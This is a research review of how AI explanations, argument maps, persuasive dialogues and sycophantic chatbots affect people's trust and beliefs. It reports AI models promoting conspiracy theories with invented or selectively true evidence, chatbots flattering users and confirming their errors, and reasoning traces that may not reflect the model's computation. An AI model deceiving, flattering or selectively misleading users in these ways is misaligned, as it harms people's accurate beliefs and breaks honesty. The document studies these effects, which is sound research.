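In a typical exercise, students read a short text and draw a map of its argument. Van Gelder writes in *Using Argument Mapping to Improve Critical Thinking Skills* (2015) that even philosophers can find this surprisingly hard. In later exercises, students map their own arguments or turn a map into an essay. They also need good feedback, which few teachers have the skill to give.

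Van Gelder pooled 26 studies that tested students before and after a one-semester course. Scores on critical-thinking tests rose by about 0.7 standard deviations on average, and by 0.85 in the 15 studies where mapping was the main activity. For comparison, he cites gains of 0.11 from a semester of ordinary college and 0.34 from critical-thinking teaching in general. The 0.34 figure comes from *Instructional Interventions Affecting Critical Thinking Skills and Dispositions* (Abrami, Bernard, Borokhovski and colleagues, 2008), which pooled 117 studies with 20,698 participants.

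Mapping looks about twice as effective as other teaching, but the two averages come from separate sets of studies. Van Gelder's average also relies on before-and-after scores, so part of the gain may come from students taking a similar test twice. A later analysis by Abrami's team suggests that retesting doesn't explain all of it. *Critical Thinking as an Instructional Goal* (2023), a summary from Clearing House Unterricht at the Technical University of Munich, gives the average effect as 0.39 in studies that only compared students before and after, and 0.30 in true experiments. If van Gelder's figure is too high by a similar amount, mapping still looks effective.

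However, other good teaching may do nearly as well. Clearing House Unterricht also reports an average effect of 0.57 for courses that combined dialogue, realistic problems and mentoring. The gain from college alone may also be larger than van Gelder assumed, since *Does College Teach Critical Thinking?* (2016) found that critical thinking improves substantially during a normal college education.

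A large randomised trial would settle much of this, but van Gelder wrote that nobody had run one. A decade later, the review *Charting the field* (2025) still found little controlled evidence. Of the 45 studies it covered, 34 were quasi-experiments, which usually compare groups without assigning people to them at random, and 26 had fewer than 50 participants. Nine judged students by the maps they produced, so their results mostly show that practice improves map drawing.

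These studies also provide very little evidence about whether mapping changes what people believe. They mainly scored tests, maps and essays, and a student can map the argument for a policy perfectly while opposing it as firmly as before. A partial exception is the critical-thinking class that Bishop and colleagues studied, where students rated how well some facts supported a conclusion. Mapping their own view might well make people less sure of it, because an empty objection box prompts them to give a reason against their answer, and giving such reasons helped in the quiz experiments by Koriat and colleagues.

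### Maps drawn by an AI

In *Graphionale*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) had an AI draw the map and tested whether it helped people judge the AI's answer. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 a question and an answer. The model broke the case for that answer into single claims and linked them as supports or objections. It then shortened each claim to a few words, such as "5am-6am", "walking toward" or "Statue of Liberty". Readers could point at a shortened claim to see the full sentence, and could open or close branches of the map.

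The model drew a map for whatever answer it received, right or wrong, so a tidy map was no evidence that the answer was right. Readers had to check what was in the boxes. Maps for wrong answers usually contained faults, and of the 60 that the researchers inspected, half drew a false conclusion from valid evidence and 43% contained false or invented evidence. Maps for right answers had almost none of these faults.

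In the main experiment, 204 people in the US each did 15 puzzles. Some got verbal puzzles, such as working out the order of seven objects from written clues. Others got visual puzzles, where they had to find the missing panel in a grid of shapes. For each kind of puzzle, some people saw the AI's reasoning as a map and others saw the same content as text with headings and bullet points. Everybody answered alone, looked at the AI's reasoning, and answered again. The AI was wrong on five of the 15 puzzles.

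The table shows how people with maps differed from people with text, in percentage points. A star marks a significant difference. Figures with "about" are not in the paper but can be worked out from its other results.

| Maps compared with text | Verbal puzzles | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | −14.4* | about +11 |
| Rejected the AI's answer when it was right | about +3 | +18.6* |
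| Replaced the AI's wrong answer with the right one | +12.7* | −23.3* |
| Judged the AI's answer correctly, over all puzzles | about +3 | −16.5* |

Wang and colleagues conclude that maps improved "trust calibration" on verbal puzzles and worsened it on visual ones. They use the term to mean whether people accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones. They report no ratings of how sure people were of each answer, so the experiment shows that maps changed people's conclusions, but it doesn't show whether their confidence fitted those conclusions any better.

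On verbal puzzles, the benefit came from the hard questions, where maps made people 19.9 points less likely to follow the AI's wrong answers. The overall gain was small because the AI was right two thirds of the time, and maps did not help people accept its right answers. Maps may have made people reject slightly more of those right answers. If that increase is real, maps would do more harm than good with an AI that is wrong less than about 15% of the time.

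The results probably differed between the two kinds of puzzle because the maps for verbal puzzles are easier to check. In a verbal puzzle, a reader can compare each box with a sentence in the clues. In a visual puzzle, the map describes shapes and shades in words such as "grayscale 199", which the reader has to match to the picture. People don't seem to have made that effort, since they spent 28 seconds on each visual puzzle with a map, compared with 37 seconds when the reasoning was written as text.

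People's ratings showed the opposite pattern. On verbal puzzles, people with maps were less satisfied than people with text, by 0.76 points on a seven-point scale, and thought they had learned less. On visual puzzles, people with maps were more satisfied, by 0.74 points, and found the reasoning more helpful. Each person saw only one format, so nobody directly chose the worse one, but a company choosing by these ratings would have picked it for both kinds of puzzle.

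Some of the dissatisfaction may be a sign that the maps worked. One participant wrote that after the AI got something wrong, "I didn't trust the AI to give me a correct answer." On verbal puzzles, the maps seemed to help mainly people who said they enjoy thinking hard, though this comes from an exploratory split of a fairly small group.

### Reasoning traces

A trace is much longer than a map and looks like a record of how the model reached its answer. The record may be inaccurate, because the text can differ from the computation that produced the answer. Companies often show users a summary instead of the full trace.

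In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) gave 559 people ten logic problems in the style of the LSAT, the US law-school admission test. Everyone had to ask an AI about each problem before answering. One group saw only the AI's answer, a second saw the answer with a short summary of its reasoning, and a third saw the full reasoning trace and then had to press a button to see the answer. The AI was right on five of the ten problems.

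| | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers out of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| People's own estimate of that number | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Average confidence in each answer | 80.7% | 83.3% | 81.1% |
| Brier score | 0.289 | 0.296 | 0.342 |

People who saw the full trace got significantly fewer answers right, but they estimated their own scores about as high as everyone else did. They overestimated by 2.4 answers, compared with 1.7 for people who saw only the answer. The gap was larger because their answers were worse, not because they were more confident.

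None of the formats helped people tell which of their answers to doubt. On average, people were only about five or six points more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, and this gap did not differ significantly between the groups. Every group's average Brier score was worse than 0.25, the score for always reporting 50%.

The summary had no clear effect on accuracy or on people's estimates, but it raised their trust in the AI from 3.61 to 3.83 on a five-point scale. This comparison is more reliable than the one with full traces, because both groups used GPT-5, while the full traces came from a different model, gpt-oss-20b. Fernandes and colleagues chose problems on which the two models scored the same, but the models may still have made different mistakes or explained them differently. The button could also have affected the results, so it is uncertain whether the full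 trace itself caused the worse answers.

People's descriptions of how they used the AI suggest why more reasoning did not help. About 35% of those with full traces relied mainly on the AI for answers. Only 21% worked out their own answer before comparing it with the AI's reasoning. Others found the trace too long, and some of them asked the AI to shorten it. The experiment had no group without AI, so it can't show whether any of the three formats was better than no help.

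### When a display helps people find an error

A display of reasoning is most useful when people can check the individual steps. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), 125 college students checked AI-written solutions to grade-school maths problems that they could probably have solved themselves. Each student saw ten solutions, nine of which contained a planted mistake. Students who saw the steps as a diagram of linked boxes found the faulty step 85% of the time, compared with 66% for those who read plain text.

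Finding the faulty step is a better measure here than spotting that a solution is wrong, because a student who called all ten solutions wrong would have been right 90% of the time. The boxes and arrows may not be why the diagram beat plain text, though. Two other formats, one with highlighted steps and one laid out like computer code, also beat plain text and did not differ significantly from the diagram. All three summarised the problem and gave each quantity its own colour, so a student could quickly see whether a number in the solution matched the one in the question.

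People who can't check the steps are much harder to help. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, showed high-school graduates answers to science and maths problems from a very difficult Indian entrance exam. Half the answers were wrong. The table shows how often people accepted them.

| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
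|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

An argument for the answer made people more likely to accept it, whether it was right or wrong. Arguments on both sides made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, as the experiments on two-sided arguments would suggest. Palod and colleagues also describe traces as persuasive but not informative. Their own figures are more favorable to traces, which raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. Each format had only 25 people, so any of these differences could be partly due to chance. Still, the result is another reason not to blame the poor scores in the LSAT experiment on traces in general.

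Seeing an AI's reasoning can also lead people to ignore something they know and the AI doesn't. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), the researchers gave people a relevant piece of information and told them that the AI lacked it. Checking the AI's steps would not have shown them what was missing. People agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time without seeing its reasoning and about 81.5% of the time when they saw it. A brief explanation had as much effect as a long one, so people were probably not responding to the detail of the argument.

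Links to evidence let people check an AI's answer against something other than its own reasoning. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that access to sources may help people spot wrong answers, but citations can raise trust even when they give the answer little support. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested a display that matched an AI's claims about research papers with the evidence for them. People said they trusted the AI less when they used the display, but they did not rely on the AI significantly less, and their confidence hardly changed. With only 26 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

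People in the exam experiment also said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They accepted the AI's answer 87% of the time when they called a trace helpful and 36% of the time when they called it unhelpful. Yet their judgments were correct less often when they called the trace helpful (56%, compared with 67%). They seem to have called a trace helpful mainly when it had convinced them.

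## Conversations that argue against a false belief

Few people have strong feelings about a shape puzzle or an exam question, but someone who thinks the US government planned the 11 September 2001 attacks may have believed it for years and know a long list of supposed evidence. Many psychologists think that people adopt conspiracy theories to meet a need, such as to feel in control or unique, and that facts therefore do little to change their minds.

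Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that the facts used in earlier corrections had just been too general. People believe the same theory for different reasons, so an article against it may never mention what convinced a particular reader. A language model can respond to each person's reasons.

### The conspiracy experiments

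The researchers ran two experiments with Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Both followed the same steps:

1. The person described the theory and the evidence for it in their own words.
2. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, summarised the theory in one sentence, and the person rated that sentence from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers left out anyone who rated it below 50.
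3. A random 60% of people discussed the theory with the model, which had their reasons, their rating and an instruction to change their mind. The others chatted with it about something else, such as whether dogs are better than cats. The conversations had three rounds and took about eight minutes.
4. Everyone rated the same sentence again. People in the first experiment did so twice more, after 10 days and after two months.

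In the first experiment, which had 774 people, belief fell 16.8 points more among those who discussed their theory than among those who talked about something else. In the second, the difference was 12.3 points. Belief fell by about a fifth of its starting level in both experiments.

Belief had not significantly risen again two months later. About 14% of people did not answer the follow-ups, but even if all of them had returned to their original rating, the average effect would still have been 12.7 points. Few other experiments with AI aids have checked for effects more than a few minutes later.

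The effect was smaller, at 5.8 points, among people who called their theory extremely important to their view of the world. Similar conversations have worked on beliefs tied to prejudice. The ADL, a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, reports that they reduced antisemitic conspiracy beliefs in an experiment with 1,224 people.

The original paper contained errors, and *Science*, which published it, later issued a warning to readers. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently, and a coding mistake had added stray rows to the public data. The corrected archive from September 2026, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, has slightly smaller samples (748 and 1,346 people) and still shows belief falling by about 20%. The political scientist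 Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch, in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his students had reproduced the result in two experiments of their own. The main finding therefore looks solid, though some of the figures given here may have changed a little.

### How many people changed sides

In the first experiment, 27.4% of the people who discussed their theory ended below 50 on the scale, compared with 2.4% of the comparison group. The conversation therefore caused about one in four believers to switch belief. Nearly three quarters still leaned towards the theory or were exactly undecided, although many were less sure of it than before.

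The people who switched sides, about a quarter of the total, could have produced most of the average drop by largely giving up their theory. Someone who starts at 80 has to fall by more than 30 points to end up on the other side. If the people who switched fell by 45 points each, they would account for about 12 of the 17 points in the average, and everyone else would have fallen by an average of only six or seven. We can't tell from the published averages whether this happened.

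The average also doesn't measure how confident people were in their own conclusions. A believer whose rating falls from 70 to 20 has changed sides and become more confident, going from 70% sure of the old conclusion to 80% sure of the new one.

When a theory is false, losing confidence in it is an improvement even for someone who still thinks it is probably true. A person who gives a false theory an 80% chance of being true has a Brier score of 0.64, and a fall of 17 points improves the score to about 0.40. In *Debunkbot Analysis* (2025), Justin Dollman argues that crossing 50 has no special significance, and that a fall from 40 to 20 is as real a change as one from 80 to 40. This seems right for most decisions too. A parent who thinks there is a 30% chance that a vaccine is a cover for something sinister may still refuse it, even though they believe the theory is probably false.

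Dollman studied people who tried the same kind of chatbot on a public website after reading about it in the news. Of those who finished and shared their data, 61% became less sure of the theory they had described, 23% did not change, and 17% became surer. The most common response was a rating of 100 both before and after. These visitors had chosen to come, some were probably joking, and there was no comparison group, so the 17% may not mean that the chatbot backfired. Even so, an average fall in confidence can hide people who became surer.

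Fewer people switch when the belief matters more to their own lives. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, recruited people with negative views of the COVID-19 vaccine who believed a conspiracy theory about the disease. After a conversation with an AI, their belief fell by 7 points on average. Twelve percent of them crossed the midpoint of the scale, compared with fewer than 1% of people who talked about something else.

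Only one of these experiments measured opinion and confidence separately. Havin and Kleinman (2025), in *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?*, asked 200 Hebrew speakers five questions about policy, such as whether to tax food high in saturated fat. People answered yes or no and rated their confidence from 1 to 10. They then discussed the questions on Telegram, or read a paragraph about each, and answered again. Half of them had a human partner and half had a bot based on GPT-4, and everyone knew which.

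People changed 18% to 24% of their answers, depending on the group, with no significant difference between bots and humans. Confidence rose by about the same amount whether people kept their answer or switched, and those who switched were surer of the new answer than they had been of the old one.

This rise in confidence is hard to justify because the researchers had picked the bot's opinions at random. A conversation with a partner who is equally likely to take either side shouldn't make people more certain on average unless they learn something useful from it. The experiment had no group that answered twice with neither a conversation nor a paragraph in between, so some of the change may have come from thinking about the questions again. The conspiracy chatbot always argued against what people believed, which may be why it left so many of them less sure.

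### Facts or a friendly manner

A chatbot might change people's minds because it has good evidence, or because it is patient and polite. In *Just the facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2025) tested eight versions of the conversation on 1,297 people. The effect remained when the AI was brief, when it gave information without otherwise trying to persuade, and when people knew it was meant to change their minds. It disappeared only when the researchers told the AI to persuade people without using counterevidence.

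According to Nieman Lab's *An AI chatbot helped Americans who believe in conspiracy theories* (2024), another follow-up removed the politeness and the attempts to build rapport, and the conversations worked just as well. People who said they had changed their minds mostly gave the AI's evidence as the reason.

These conversations can work even when the evidence is very new. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* describes an experiment with 789 people in the days after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024. A five-turn conversation with a language model reduced belief in conspiracy theories about the shooting by 0.38 standard deviations compared with control groups that included people who read a fact sheet.

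These results make it very likely that the conversations need facts, or at least claims that sound like facts, to work. They don't show that the claims have to be true. In the 2024 experiments, a professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 claims by the AI as true and the other one as misleading, so the experiments couldn't show the effect of false evidence.

### When the AI argues for the conspiracy

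*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies involving 3,996 Americans, each of whom named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A random half then talked to an AI that argued the theory was true, and the other half to one that argued it was false. In three of the studies, the researchers allowed the AI to make up evidence.

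The table shows the average change in belief on the scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Told to argue for the theory | Told to argue against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

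GPT-4o raised belief in the theories about as much as it lowered it, with or without its safeguards. Some newer models were better at one than the other, but most could do both. About nine in ten of the theories were false, yet people rated the arguments for them as slightly stronger than the arguments against them (4.1 and 3.8 out of 5 in the first study) and said they had learned more from the arguments in favor.

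GPT-5.2 was the exception. When researchers told it to promote a theory, it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and refused in another 15.6%. Belief in the theory fell by an average of 14 points.

These people were easier to move than the believers in the 2024 experiments. They all started between 25 and 75, with an average of about 55 in the first study, so a 12-point fall was enough to take a typical participant across the midpoint. The results show that an AI can push undecided people either way, but not that it could talk a firm sceptic into a conspiracy theory as easily as it talks some believers out of one.

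#### Large changes

In the first study, 16% of people changed their belief by at least 40 points when the AI argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued for the theory. Costello and colleagues suggest that the truth may have an advantage when people revise a belief drastically.

Part of this difference may come from the scale. People who start above 60 can't rise by 40 points, nor can those who start below 40 fall by that much. Since the average starting point was 55, more people probably had room for a large fall than for a large rise. The same difference appeared with the newer models in the fourth study, but a comparison that accounted for how far each person could move in each direction would be more convincing.

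#### Corrections

Every participant who had talked to an AI that promoted a theory learned afterwards that the AI had probably misled them. A new instance of GPT-4o read the whole conversation and rebutted each false claim. In the first study, belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below its level before the AI promoted it.

In the fourth study, people who had heard arguments against their theory also got a corrective conversation, and it did not undo their change of mind. The corrections therefore reversed the harm without losing the benefit. However, they came within minutes, from a system with a full record of the first AI's claims. A person who hears a false argument from a chatbot at home usually has neither advantage, and it is unclear whether a correction would work as well after the new belief had lasted for months.

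#### An instruction to be accurate

When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate claims, its ability to promote conspiracy theories fell by almost two thirds, while its ability to argue against them hardly changed. The drop had two causes. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, the model did not really argue for it, and often ended up arguing against it while listing accurate facts. Belief in the theory fell by 14 points in those conversations. In the rest, the model did argue for the theory but was only 64% as effective as before.

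Costello and colleagues attribute the drop largely to the conversations where the model changed sides, but from their figures, weaker arguments seem to have mattered at least as much. If the model had always tried to promote the theory, the rise would have been about 7.6 points, or 64% of the earlier effect. The fall from 11.9 to 7.6 is more than half of the total drop to 4.6.

The remaining rise shows that true statements can mislead people. An AI can truthfully say that the US government once ran secret drug experiments on its own citizens, and let the reader conclude that the government is probably hiding something similar now. When the AI was instructed to be accurate, only about 6% of its claims supporting the theories were clearly false, so checking an AI's claims one at a time would miss most of this kind of deception.

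#### What people would post

The fourth study also asked people to write a social media post about their theory and say whether they would publish it. After the AI argued against the theory, the share who would publish a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would publish one opposing it rose by 22. Arguments for the theory had much less effect. Even with the most effective model, the share who would publish a supporting post rose by about nine points, which could be due to chance.

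The difference was just as large among people whose belief had not moved towards the AI's side. They may have worried about looking foolish if they shared something false. A researcher who measured only public posts would therefore overestimate the truth's advantage in changing people's minds, because some people had only become more careful about expressing their view.

### Do people argue less with an AI?

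Tomaino's studies of everyday opinions give a reason to be suspicious of all these changes. People in those studies argued back less and changed their views more when they thought they were talking to a chatbot. If conspiracy believers also argued back less, their belief would have fallen partly because they were reluctant to defend it.

Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert. Belief fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 points for other poorly supported beliefs, and the label made no significant difference. Some people realized the "expert" was an AI, but excluding them did not change the result.

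Ballot and colleagues found the opposite of Tomaino's result. Some of their participants thought they were debating a journalist, a communication student or a trainee social worker. Compared with the control group, these participants' belief in the COVID-19 theory fell by 13.8 points, while belief among those who knew they were talking to an AI fell by 7.9 points. These two groups did not differ significantly in how much they reported silently arguing back. The researchers had removed 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, so those who remained may have been more trusting than average, which could explain some of the gap.

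People may care less about whether morning or evening exercise is better than about a vaccine they distrust, so they may be more willing to let an AI change their minds about exercise. This is a guess, because no experiment has varied both the label and how much the topic matters.

Another possibility is that people are persuaded by whichever source seems neutral. Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes a study by Tormala and Lu in which people were more open to opposing messages with an AI label, because they considered AI better informed and less biased. Ballot's participants saw the supposed human as more neutral than the AI, and that difference statistically explained much of the human's advantage. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026), people also found a model less persuasive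 when they had reason to think it was politically biased.

The magazine Reason reports another experiment in which people who believed they were debating an AI moved more towards their opponent's side. But the researchers did not assign that belief at random, so some people may have concluded that their opponent was an AI because they found it unusually convincing.

### Debiasing or persuasion?

Costello and colleagues conclude from the 2024 experiments that many conspiracy believers will change their views if they get strong enough evidence. Stafford is also optimistic in *Language models are persuasive*. He points out that people generally adjust their views to new evidence, and that anyone who hears an AI argue for one side will probably hear the other side elsewhere. If he is right, a persuasive AI mostly gives people information they lacked.

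Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, argue that some of the change may come from people deferring to a machine they imagine knows everything, and that the experiments did not measure what people thought the AI was. They also read transcripts of people who resisted, one of whom told the AI, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker." These people had rejected the AI as a source, so better evidence from it might not have helped.

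The conversations fail without evidence, but that could be because people weigh the evidence or because they defer to the AI, since someone who defers to an AI about facts also needs it to state some. Comparing responses to true and invented evidence would help separate the two explanations, and in the 2026 studies the average person responded almost the same way to both. Costello and colleagues attribute this to people being unable to check facts during a conversation. People who trusted AI more also moved further in both directions, which suggests that part of the effect depends on taking the AI's word.

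The effect on other beliefs is also weak evidence of better reasoning. In 2024, people who had discussed one conspiracy theory became slightly less inclined to believe 15 others, by about 3 points. In the 2026 studies, arguments for one theory made people more inclined to believe others too. The 2024 result could mean that people had become more critical overall, but a general change in how plausible conspiracies seem would explain both results.

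A better test would use conspiracy theories that are true. In the 2024 experiments, a few people happened to name one, such as the CIA's MK-Ultra programme of drug experiments. Their belief did not fall. This is the result one would hope for, but it comes from at most a couple of dozen people. The model could also identify these theories as true and may not have argued against them very hard, so the result may reflect the AI's judgment more than the person's.

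This evidence suggests that the conversations persuade people, and that they reduce error when the AI is honest and well informed. That helps someone who has believed a false theory for years, and it counts as debiasing if debiasing means reducing error. But there is no evidence that the conversations make people better at judging new claims, and Rani and colleagues found no such improvement with fake news.

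## When confidence rises and accuracy does not

The chatbots in the conspiracy experiments had instructions to argue for a particular side. Chatbots without such instructions tend to agree with whatever the user seems to think. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of truth. It comes partly from training, because developers reward models for replies that people rate highly, and people often rate agreement highly.

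*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows that an AI can make people surer of a wrong answer without saying anything false, just by choosing which true examples to give. This can happen even to a perfectly rational person.

### How true examples can mislead

Batista and Griffiths imagine a person who is trying to work out a hidden rule from examples. Their argument has four steps:

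1. The person sees a first example and judges how likely each possible rule is.
2. She tells the AI one of these rules. If she thinks a rule has a 50% chance of being right, there is a 50% chance that she names it.
3. The AI replies with an example that fits the rule she named, instead of a random example of the real rule.
4. She doesn't know this, so she treats the example as a random one and updates her beliefs.

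She updates with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for how evidence should change a belief:

p(*h* | *d*) = p(*d* | *h*) × p(*h*) / p(*d*)

Here p(*h*) is the probability she gave to rule *h* before she saw the new example *d*, p(*d* | *h*) is how likely the example would be if *h* were the rule, and p(*d*) is how likely she thought the example was overall.

Suppose 100 people have seen the sequence 2-4-6. Each gives a 50% chance to rule A, "even numbers that go up by two", and 50% to rule B, "any even numbers". The real rule is B. Every sequence that fits A goes up by two. Suppose one in ten of the sequences that fit B also goes up by two.

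Fifty people name rule A, and the AI gives them a sequence such as 8-10-12. Their belief in A rises to 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1), or 91%. Of the other fifty, who name rule B, 45 get a sequence such as 14-2-8, which rules out A. The remaining five happen to get a sequence that goes up by two, so they also become 91% sure of A.

Everybody is now much more confident, but the average belief in A is still 50%, because 55 people give A a 91% chance and 45 give it no chance. If the AI had given random examples of the real rule instead, about 90 of the 100 people would have seen a sequence that ruled out A, and the average belief in B would have risen from 50% to 91%.

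The same thing happens with any number of rules. Averaged over all the rules people might name, the AI produces each example exactly as often as people expected to see it, so the examples can't move the group's average belief. Each person can still become more certain over several rounds, because the AI keeps sending examples that fit the rule she named.

The result depends on two assumptions. The first is that not everyone names the rule they think is most likely. If everyone did, the average would move towards whichever rule was already popular. For example, if all 100 people had started 60% sure of A, they would all have named A and ended up 94% sure of it. The second is that people don't realise the AI is fitting its examples to their guess. Someone who knew this would learn nothing from 8-10-12 and would stay at 50%.

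### The number-rule experiment

Batista and Griffiths tested the argument on 557 people with a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. The hidden rule was that all three numbers must be even. People saw 2-4-6, said what they thought the rule was, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to be right. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 then gave them a new sequence, and they answered again, for three rounds in total. The researchers randomly assigned people to different versions of the AI.

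| How the AI chose its sequences | People who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| From a fixed list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the person's rule | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To fit the person's rule | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| With no instruction about choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

In a fifth version, the AI had instructions to praise people's thinking, and 11.8% of them found the rule.

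Very few people found the rule with either the ordinary chatbot or the one that deliberately fitted its examples to their guesses, and their confidence rose slightly. People given random examples were five times as likely to find the rule as those who used the ordinary chatbot.

About 70% of the people who got random examples still failed, but they were much less sure of their wrong answers. The published averages combine them with the people who succeeded, but even if everyone who found the rule had lost all 100 points of confidence, those who failed would still have lost almost 39 points on average. By contrast, people who failed with the AI that fitted its examples to their guess became 10.5 points more confident.

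In the random group, 16.1% of people dropped out before giving a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those whose AI fitted its examples to their guess, perhaps because the random group's task was more frustrating. The dropouts can't explain the result, because even if their confidence had not changed at all, the average fall would still have been about 48 points.

Surprisingly, random sequences worked better than sequences chosen to contradict people. A likely reason is that one contradiction usually disproves only part of a guess. If someone guesses "goes up by two", the AI might show 2-8-14, and the person can switch to "even numbers that go up". A random sequence may fit neither pattern.

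The evidence on confidence is stronger than that on discovery of the rule. The difference in discovery between the AI whose examples fitted people's guesses and the one whose examples contradicted them could be due to chance, and the comparison between the ordinary chatbot and random examples was exploratory. People were also unusually dependent on the AI because they could only wait for the next example, whereas in Wason's original puzzle they could propose their own sequences and learn whether these fitted the rule.

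### When the AI has something to add

In most conversations, an AI has information that doesn't depend on the user's guess. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested the effect of sycophancy in that more common situation. Its 1,510 participants each made ten of 30 decisions, such as how much money to give a stranger, how to invest a sum, or how much tax somebody owed. They first said which way they were leaning, then decided without AI, after about three minutes with an ordinary chatbot, or after a similar conversation with a chatbot instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

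The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the person's leaning. Yet the gap between the decisions of people who leaned in opposite directions was 0.22 standard deviations smaller than without AI. The gap should have grown if people had taken the chatbot's considerations at face value, and 82% of the 249 researchers who predicted the result expected it to grow.

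On questions with a correct answer, people also made smaller errors, by 0.12 standard deviations, and became more confident, as they should with a good aid. Their confidence rose on questions of preference too, where there is no way to tell whether the increase was justified.

Of the considerations the more sycophantic chatbot gave, 77% supported the person's leaning. The gap with this chatbot was about the same as without AI, so the extra sycophancy removed the benefit without pushing people further apart.

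Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect chatbots to agree with them and discount the agreement. Their evidence is that the gap shrank less among people who use AI less than once a week, who may not know that chatbots tend to agree with users. If they are right, the Bayesian argument is often wrong to assume that real users don't notice what the AI is doing.

The two experiments also differ in what people could learn from the AI. In the number puzzle, the sequences were the only evidence, so people could learn almost nothing from an AI that chose sequences to fit their guesses. A chatbot that explains how tax brackets work is useful even if it also praises the user's first estimate. Sycophancy therefore seems most dangerous when the AI has little independent information or withholds what it has.

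The finding probably applies to other current chatbots. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 other models, and all of them gave more supporting than opposing considerations on average. The models showed no trend towards more sycophancy since 2024.

Political views may be different. Batista and Griffiths describe experiments by Rathje and colleagues (2025) in which brief conversations with a sycophantic AI made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. People also rated themselves as more intelligent and empathetic. But according to Conlon and Schwardmann, only models instructed to be sycophantic had these effects on attitudes, and standard models did not.

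An agreeable AI can also do harm by leaving mistakes uncorrected. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025), 24 students tried to repair two faulty machine-learning programs, one with a chatbot that corrected their misconceptions and one with a chatbot that confirmed them. They achieved 49% of the possible improvement in the program's score with the corrective chatbot and 5% with the agreeable one, a gain not significantly above zero.

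Before and after each task, the students rated 12 statements about the program from −100 (sure it is false) to 100 (sure it is true). The corrective chatbot moved their wrong beliefs towards the truth, and the agreeable one left them about where they were. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many of their beliefs were correct, so the measurable difference was in how strongly they held them. Bo and colleagues had used the solutions to tell both chatbots what each student was getting wrong. An ordinary chatbot would not have that information and might correct fewer mistakes.

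### Better answers, even more confidence

Even an AI that isn't sycophantic can make people overconfident. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) asked people to answer yes-or-no reasoning questions and estimate how likely they were to be right. In a first experiment without AI, people got 66% right and were 70% confident on average, so they were overconfident by only four points. The study's five language models were overconfident by 20 to 60 points.

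In a second experiment, people answered, saw the answer from GPT-4o, o1 or Llama 3.1, and could then revise their own. Some also saw how confident the model was. A comparison group could revise without seeing anything from a model.

AI answers raised accuracy by 5.6 to 7 points but raised confidence more. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew by 4.2 points when people saw only the answer and by 7.6 points when they also saw the model's confidence. Overconfidence roughly doubled in the first case and tripled in the second. Showing the model's confidence did not significantly improve accuracy, so it mostly increased overconfidence.

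Almost all of the change in accuracy and overconfidence occurred on questions where people had started out unsure. On those questions, seeing both the model's answer and its confidence raised people's accuracy by 11.9 points and their overconfidence by 14.1. Neither changed much on questions where people had been relatively confident, so the AI did little for people who were confident and wrong, although they most needed correcting.

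The models helped even though they were only about as accurate as the people, or slightly better, because people and models were unsure about different questions. When someone had no idea, the model's answer was usually of average quality, which was better than her guess.

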